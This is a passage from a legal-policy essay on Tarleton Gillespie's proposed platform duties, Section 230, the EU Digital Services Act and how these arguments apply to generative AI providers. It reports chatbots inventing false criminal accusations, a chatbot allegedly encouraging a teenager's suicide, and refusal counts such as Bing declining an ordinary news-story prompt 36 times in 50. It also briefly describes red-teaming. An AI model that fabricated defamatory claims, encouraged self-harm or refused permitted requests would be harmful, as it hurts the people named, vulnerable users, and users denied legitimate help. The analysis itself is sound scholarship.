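Disclosure looks like the mildest of the duties Gillespie proposes. It is also politically convenient because it avoids the deadlock between Democrats and Republicans over how much content platforms should remove, as Goldman notes in *Talk Notes on the Constitutionality of Transparency Requirements for Internet Services*.

Goldman (2022), in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency*, considers mandatory disclosure a dead end. He worries mainly about regulators checking whether disclosures are accurate. Suppose a company reports that it removes all harassment it finds. To test this, officials would have to decide for themselves which posts were harassment. Goldman expects companies to avoid trouble by making the decisions regulators prefer, so disclosure would end up controlling speech much as a direct order would.

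The constitutional dispute is largely about which test applies. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court made it fairly easy for states to require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. In 2022 the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits indicated that this test also governs the disclosure rules in Texas's and Florida's moderation laws. Goldman (2023) objects that the Court designed the test for a narrow set of situations. The Supreme Court later vacated both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice* for other reasons.

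Courts have since disagreed. California's law AB 587 required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against those requirements in 2024. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had supported X's position because it feared a ruling for California would endanger the press's editorial independence.

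New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, and X sued again. In August 2026 a federal trial judge in Manhattan, John Cronan, dismissed the suit. He held that the law only required companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026).

A separate New York law requires platforms to have policies and procedures on hateful conduct. In June 2026 the state's highest court concluded that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, because companies don't have to adopt the state's definition of "hateful conduct". Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports that the decision will affect a federal challenge by the legal blogger Eugene Volokh and the video site Rumble.

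The duties Gillespie proposes are probably safest where they leave the definitions to the company. A requirement to publish figures on complaints, removals and appeals should be easier to defend than a requirement to report on controversial categories that legislators have picked. But Goldman's point about checking accuracy applies to both requirements.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone much further. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the conditional immunity for hosts but adds duties, the heaviest of which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Small companies are exempt from many of the others.

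| Gillespie's proposal | Closest duty under the DSA |
|---|---|
| Reports on moderation | Regular public reports, and a stated reason for each removal |
| Data for researchers | The largest platforms must give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks |
| Audits | The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year |
| Minimum standards and appeal | A system for reporting illegal content, an internal appeal, and access to outside dispute bodies |
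| Shared practice, ombudsman, expert panel, regulator's advice | Voluntary codes of conduct, and regulators with binding powers; no ombudsman at each platform |
| Money for support groups and digital literacy | None; the largest platforms pay a fee, but it funds their own supervision |
| Labour protections | None; the largest platforms must report on moderators' training and support |
| Portable block lists and flags | None |
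| Periodic review | The European Commission must evaluate the act by November 2027 and every five years after that |

Under the DSA, a platform's immunity does not depend on these duties. A platform that neglects them risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it does not become liable for its users' posts. Gillespie never says what should happen to a platform that fails to meet its obligations. Removing a company's whole immunity over a late report would be far too harsh. Fines are more sensible, but they would work just as well if the duties were not tied to immunity.

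In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for the misleading design of its blue check marks, a deficient archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers seeking public data. None of these concerned a failure to delete posts, so the case supports Gillespie's view that a regulator can police how a platform behaves without dictating what it removes. However, the case was slow, with the fine coming two years after the Commission opened its investigation.

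Access for researchers has also been slow. Vetted researchers could not apply for data that platforms do not publish until October 29, 2025. Earlier that month, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok made even public data too hard to obtain.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed public duties. The Harvard Law Review's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2024) discusses a 2023 Senate bill that would have made reporting and disclosure mandatory for social media platforms.

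Other members of Congress want to set an end date for Section 230. In 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed ending it after December 31, 2025. The bill did nothing else, as Techdirt's *Bipartisan Bill To Repeal Section 230 Defended In Facts-Optional Op-Ed* points out. Pallone dismissed warnings that reform would "break the internet" as scare tactics, according to Reason's *Ending Section 230 Would Kill the Internet as We Know It*. Courts continued to apply the statute after the proposed end date. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law.

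An end date is a crude version of Gillespie's periodic review. It would put pressure on Congress to revisit the statute, but if the parties failed to agree, the immunity would disappear and no public duties would replace it. Agreement would be difficult because, as Citron and Mary Anne Franks (2020) observe, conservatives attack Section 230 for letting companies silence viewpoints and liberals for letting them profit from harmful speech.

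The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, is closer to Citron and Wittes's proposal. It would require larger social media companies to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms do not cause foreseeable injury or death. Companies that failed to do so would lose their immunity.

### Gillespie's doubts

Gillespie is not sure that his own proposals would be enough. Near the end of the 2018 article, he warns that small improvements might "hold the existing logic of content moderation in place". He thinks most people picture moderation as a gate that lets some posts through and stops others.

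Gillespie wants new policy to account for how users' posts and platforms' interventions keep influencing each other. He wants it to base platforms' obligations on how they tune what people contribute, through design as well as policy. He also wants it to make platforms responsible for the indirect consequences of systems that are working properly, as well as for misuse.

The requirement about indirect consequences is the most demanding. If a feed spreads a false rumour because it promotes whatever people react to, the system has worked as designed, and none of the twelve duties clearly covers that case. The DSA comes closer, since it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design poses to elections, among other things.

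In *Custodians of the Internet*, Gillespie dismisses more moderators, better software and more transparency as "just tweaks". He wants platforms to share both the labour and the judgment of moderation with their users. For example, users could tag YouTube videos as violent or false, and others could subscribe to filters based on the tags. He admits this might make "filter bubbles" worse.

From 2009, Facebook users could veto a policy if 30 percent of them took part in a vote. In 2012 only 0.038 percent voted, and the company abolished the system. Gillespie thinks Facebook should have treated the system as a clumsy first step and improved it, since hundreds of thousands of people had voted on an obscure data policy.

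By 2020 he was looking beyond social media. In his part of the joint article, he points out that app stores, payment services and cloud companies also decide who can speak, often less visibly than Facebook does. One of his examples is his employer, Microsoft, which urged the right-wing network Gab to leave its cloud service. In their conclusion, Gillespie and Aufderheide argue that different kinds of service should have different obligations, but that all of them should be required to provide some transparency. They also want regulators to acknowledge that platforms resemble public utilities. This comparison is hard to reconcile with Gillespie's claim that moderation is what platforms sell, because a utility normally has to serve everybody.

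In *The Fact of Content Moderation*, Gillespie (2023) urges fellow researchers not to solve the platforms' problems on the platforms' terms. Companies can favour friendly academics when they share data, and even researchers without access may adopt the industry's idea of what the problem is. He acknowledges that this advice may sound odd coming from a Microsoft employee.

The commentary raises problems for two of Gillespie's earlier proposals. In 2018 he suggested extending a research partnership between Facebook and the Social Science Research Council to all platforms. He also proposed outside bodies to hear the public's complaints. Facebook has since set up an Oversight Board to review some of its decisions, which Gillespie describes as the company "extruding out a part of itself so as to partner with it". The European rules address part of his concern about data, because regulators decide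 which researchers qualify for access.

Gillespie argues that the mere existence of moderation as an institution may matter more than how well companies do it. He expects the agencies, professions and partnerships that have grown up around moderation to outlast the platforms. The duties he proposed in 2018 would create more such agencies, professions and partnerships.

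## Applying the argument to AI providers

Gillespie has studied the stories that chatbots generate and, with colleagues, the people who test AI models. Neither work mentions Section 230, and he does not seem to have applied his liability argument to generative AI anywhere else. This section therefore extends his argument by applying his categories to AI providers, and he might not accept its conclusions.

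### Gillespie on generative AI

Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, asked what chatbots write when a request leaves the characters' identities open. In March and April 2023, he ran five prompts fifty times each on ChatGPT, Google Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI. The tools sometimes refused, so he and his assistants read and classified the remaining 954 responses.

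One prompt asked for a story in which two people fall in love and live happily ever after. Of the 198 stories the tools produced, one was clearly about a same-sex couple, while three ended with a character dying. Only seven of the lovers' 376 jobs were not white-collar. Another prompt asked for a family quarrel on a significant holiday. Of the 154 stories that named the holiday, 139 were set on Thanksgiving.

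The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so these numbers are weak evidence about current models. Gillespie does not offer them as statistical measures. His method remains more relevant than the numbers. Many early studies prompted a model once and reported the answer, which he compares to a car maker declaring an engine safe after one lap of the track.

Gillespie got a story about two men every time he asked for one, so a designer could reply that anyone who wants such a story can request it. But people often keep the defaults, and Gillespie thinks visibility also matters for those who would never ask. He has a similar worry about feeds, where a company's choices also determine what people see without asking for it.

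One large difference is that a chatbot writes each answer for a single user, who cannot know what everyone else received. Researchers can examine what a television network broadcasts and, with more difficulty, what circulates on a social network.

Gillespie discloses his job at Microsoft in the article and states that nobody there directed or reviewed the research.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) discuss the work of red-teamers, who attack a model as a hostile user might, such as by trying to get hateful or dangerous answers from it, so that the company can fix its weaknesses. The essay is a set of observations, not an empirical study, and all four authors work at Microsoft Research.

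Gillespie and his co-authors see AI companies repeating the early history of content moderation. Social media companies first let their own employees judge what was harmful, and those employees often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI companies also started by relying on their own staff and improvised lists of harms. They admit that models will produce harmful content, but seldom explain how they decide what counts as harmful.

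### Three kinds of service

Suppose a chatbot, asked about the accountant from the earlier example, invents a conviction for theft. By Gillespie's definition, the company is not acting as a platform, because its own product wrote the answer. It is closer to a newspaper or broadcaster. If his argument justifies more liability for a company that promotes a user's accusation, it justifies at least as much for one whose product invented the accusation.

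The comparison with broadcasting is imperfect. A broadcaster addresses an audience and can check a programme before it airs, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to one person, like a telephone call, and nobody at the company reads it first. A chatbot uses a huge body of published text to compose a private message, which is roughly the reverse of what Gillespie's hybrid platforms do.

An AI summary is harder to classify. A review site's software might condense forty reviews of the accountant, several of which complain about high fees, into a statement that clients accuse her of stealing. The hybrid category covers the choice of which complaints to feature, but the accusation came from the company's software. If a reviewer had accused her of theft and the summary repeated it accurately, the case would look more like a promoted post.

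Courts have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search preview placed his name next to words from an unrelated case about indecency with a child. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit held Google immune because it had only displayed excerpts of someone else's text. An AI summary, however, can contain sentences that appear in none of its sources. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), warns clients that a summary of user reviews may count as new content.

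The social network X combines several of these roles. Its users ask Grok, its built-in chatbot, whether a war video in their feed is genuine. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, separates the video, which a user posted, from Grok's verdict, for which X may be partly responsible. He relies on a Fourth Circuit ruling that Section 230 did not bar claims against Public Data, a company that allegedly introduced errors when it processed public records. X would have a better defence if Grok merely pointed to other people's reporting.

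In Gillespie's terms, X would be a conduit when it delivers the video to the poster's followers, a hybrid when its feed promotes the video to strangers, and something like a content provider when Grok calls the video real. He allowed for such distinctions when he suggested that Congress might examine parts of a platform separately.

Some services that host other companies' models, such as Hugging Face, store model files for people to download. Hugging Face's users supply most of its models, so it resembles a platform in Gillespie's sense. It might become a hybrid if it promoted some models over others to keep people on the site. Other services, including Microsoft's cloud business, run another developer's model on their own computers and send the answers to customers.

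Under the second form, immunity for the same false statement about the accountant might, oddly, depend on whose computers produced it. A cloud company can argue that the answer is information from somebody else because the developer and the customer are responsible for it. A developer that ran the model itself could not argue this. If the cloud company were immune, the accountant could still try to sue the developer, but that wouldn't help her much if the developer were abroad or anonymous.

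Calling an AI provider a "platform" does not settle whether it is responsible for its chatbot's answers. OpenAI lets other companies build products on its models, which makes it a platform in the programmer's sense but not in Gillespie's. In *The Platformization of Everything*, Helmond (2026) extends "platformization", her 2015 term for the way platforms expand beyond their own boundaries, to include AI-centred companies. The term helps describe how these companies grow, but a court could not use it to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot says.

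### Whose information is it?

The legal dispute is over whether a chatbot's answer is information from "another" provider. Jess Miers, who then worked for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt in March 2023 for applying Section 230 to chatbots. She compared ChatGPT to search engines and autocomplete, which also use predictive software and existing material to respond to what a user types. A person who asks for a poem accusing a neighbour of theft has supplied the accusation.

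A related argument is that a chatbot only remixes training data written by other people. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information appeared nowhere in the data. The reply is convincing when the model invented the falsehood, but few plaintiffs will be able to search everything a model was trained on. The remixing argument is also stronger when a model repeats a falsehood from a website.

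The argument against immunity is that an AI company is responsible at least "in part" for creating a chatbot's answer, which makes the company itself an information content provider. Christopher Cox, who wrote the law with Ron Wyden, told the Washington Post in 2023 that Section 230 would not be a defence when ChatGPT creates the content at issue. Wyden also opposed extending the law's protection to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*.

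Cox and Wyden had just told the Supreme Court that Section 230 protects recommendations. They therefore distinguish arranging other people's content from generating new content, while Gillespie distinguishes delivering content from selecting it. A chatbot's own answer is unprotected under either distinction.

Miers has since reversed her position. She says in Brown's Reason article *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes providers at least partial creators of the output. She would still excuse a company if it had taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them.

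Some people have suggested treating the chatbot itself as the other "information content provider". The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that giving the company immunity for its chatbot's libels would leave the victim with nobody to sue. In an ordinary Section 230 case, the victim can at least try to find the user who wrote the post.

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley give the most detailed treatment in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They examine liability for defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death, using the kinds of output that red-teamers have obtained from models. They conclude that Section 230 immunity depends heavily on how a system works. A tool that copies a passage from a web page has a better claim to immunity than one that composes its own sentences, and many products do both.

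Henderson and colleagues also identify a bad incentive. A company that does nothing about false answers may keep its immunity, while one that trains its model to avoid them may lose it by becoming more involved in the output. Prodigy faced much the same problem in 1995. Based on the purpose of Section 230(c)(2), Henderson and colleagues propose that a good-faith effort to reduce false speech should not increase a company's liability.

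This rule is sensible and could be combined with Gillespie's proposal, which would also protect good-faith moderation. However, a model's developer usually does much of the equivalent work in training, before there is a statement to remove. A court would find it hard to separate the training that makes a model safer from the training that makes it more engaging.

### What the courts have done

Courts have decided the best-known cases against AI providers without settling the Section 230 question.

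*Walters v. OpenAI* began after ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The accusation was false. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230, and the court did not rule on it.

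*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, and it did not invoke Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She let most of the claims proceed, including product-liability claims about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

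OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the application of Section 230 to generative AI output as an issue of first impression.

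Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. Section 230 should offer little help against that claim, because OpenAI made those statements itself. The law could matter more for their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice.

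Villanueva recommends a similar approach for Grok. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, so it could investigate whether X led users to trust an unreliable tool without deciding whose speech Grok's answers are. Whether it does so depends on its priorities, however, and it has already set aside one of its own 2024 judgments on the ground that the judgment burdened AI innovation.

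The closest rulings on Section 230 come from the federal trial court in Northern California and concern social networks that use generative AI. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), the court held that X did not lose its immunity by moderating with AI. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), it treated Meta's contribution to advertisements on its services as a question of fact, so Meta could not rely on immunity at the outset. Gillespie's distinction between moderating posts and assembling a product would lead to similar results.

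Plaintiffs can often avoid the question by challenging the product's design. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects such claims against AI developers to survive early motions to dismiss more often than claims about publishing other people's content. Gillespie's liability rule doesn't address design claims against either AI developers or social media companies.

Congress could also settle the matter. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 immunity for claims involving generative AI, but it did not pass. Brown thinks a blanket exclusion would be a mistake because responsibility varies with the product, the safeguards and the user's request, and because small companies might find the risk too great. But a court can consider those differences when it decides whether a company was at fault. *Walters* shows that an AI provider can win without immunity,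 though OpenAI had to defend the case for almost two years.

### Obligations without an immunity to trade

Gillespie argues that companies owe the public something in return for the gift of immunity under Section 230. This argument does not apply to AI providers if they have no immunity for what their models write. His argument about an implicit contract with the public still applies, since people may now rely on chatbots for some of the same purposes as social media.

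Gilad Abiri, a law professor, reaches a similar position in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025). He regards generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media because all three concentrate control over information in a few companies and use algorithms to shape what people learn. In his view, rules aimed at measurable risks such as bias or threats to national security miss the broader problem of whether the public can trust the institutions that inform it. He wants lawmakers to require transparency and accountability early, which they failed to do with social media.

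Abiri's comparison is a better argument for public duties than for any particular liability rule. Search engines and social networks mostly present other people's material, while AI models generate new material, and Section 230 protection depends on that difference.

Several of Gillespie's twelve proposals would also apply to AI providers, and protection for workers needs the least adaptation. Gillespie and colleagues report that Anthropic enlisted several hundred crowdworkers for early red-teaming, and that companies increasingly send such work to outside vendors, often overseas. Red-teamers see disturbing material, as moderators do, but they also have to invent it, sometimes by playing a sex trafficker or a racist. Gillespie and colleagues warn that acting against one's own values like this can cause lasting guilt. They also doubt organisers who conclude that an event did no harm because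 nobody used the on-call therapists, since workers may avoid asking for help.

Disclosure by AI providers would need new categories. A social network can count the posts it removes, but an AI provider does much of its moderating by training the model, which leaves little to count besides refusals. When Gillespie asked for a news article about a fight between a white man and a black man, Bing's creative mode refused 36 times out of 50 and ChatGPT never did. A provider could publish such figures by topic, along with the rules it trains its models to follow.

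Outsiders can run some audits without the company's help by putting the same prompt to a model many times. Gillespie did this with an ordinary account, but he could not hide his identity or rule out personalised answers. Companies can also change a model without telling anyone. A duty to give auditors anonymous access to a stable version of the model would solve much of this problem.

Giving researchers access to real conversations is a harder problem. They can prompt a model repeatedly to learn what it tends to write, but that doesn't show what people ask it or how they use the answers. Social media researchers can learn a lot from public posts, but conversations with a chatbot are private and often include medical or personal details. Vetted researchers might work with samples from which the company had removed identifying information, but even those could expose somebody.

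Appeals would also have to change. On a social network, the person who appeals is usually a user whose post was removed. The accountant in the example may never have used the chatbot that produces false statements about her, but she would still need a way to have the error corrected. Dewey's definition of a public, which Gillespie adopts, would include her.

Legislators can impose some of these duties without offering anything in return. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. But a company might challenge a duty imposed this way under the First Amendment, and the court in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

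In a second article in August 2026, Crowell & Moring drew on the California ruling on children's feeds to suggest that features which generate new content could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. The inference is shaky, because the judge reasoned that feeds were not the companies' speech because they reflect users' own interests, and a newly written answer reflects those interests less than a feed does.

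Gillespie's complaint about 1996 was that Congress granted platforms immunity without first asking for anything in return. Congress has not yet done this with AI providers, so it could still attach public duties to any new immunity it creates. Miers expects generative AI to eventually need its own immunity. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how it built and tested the model and keep it up to date.
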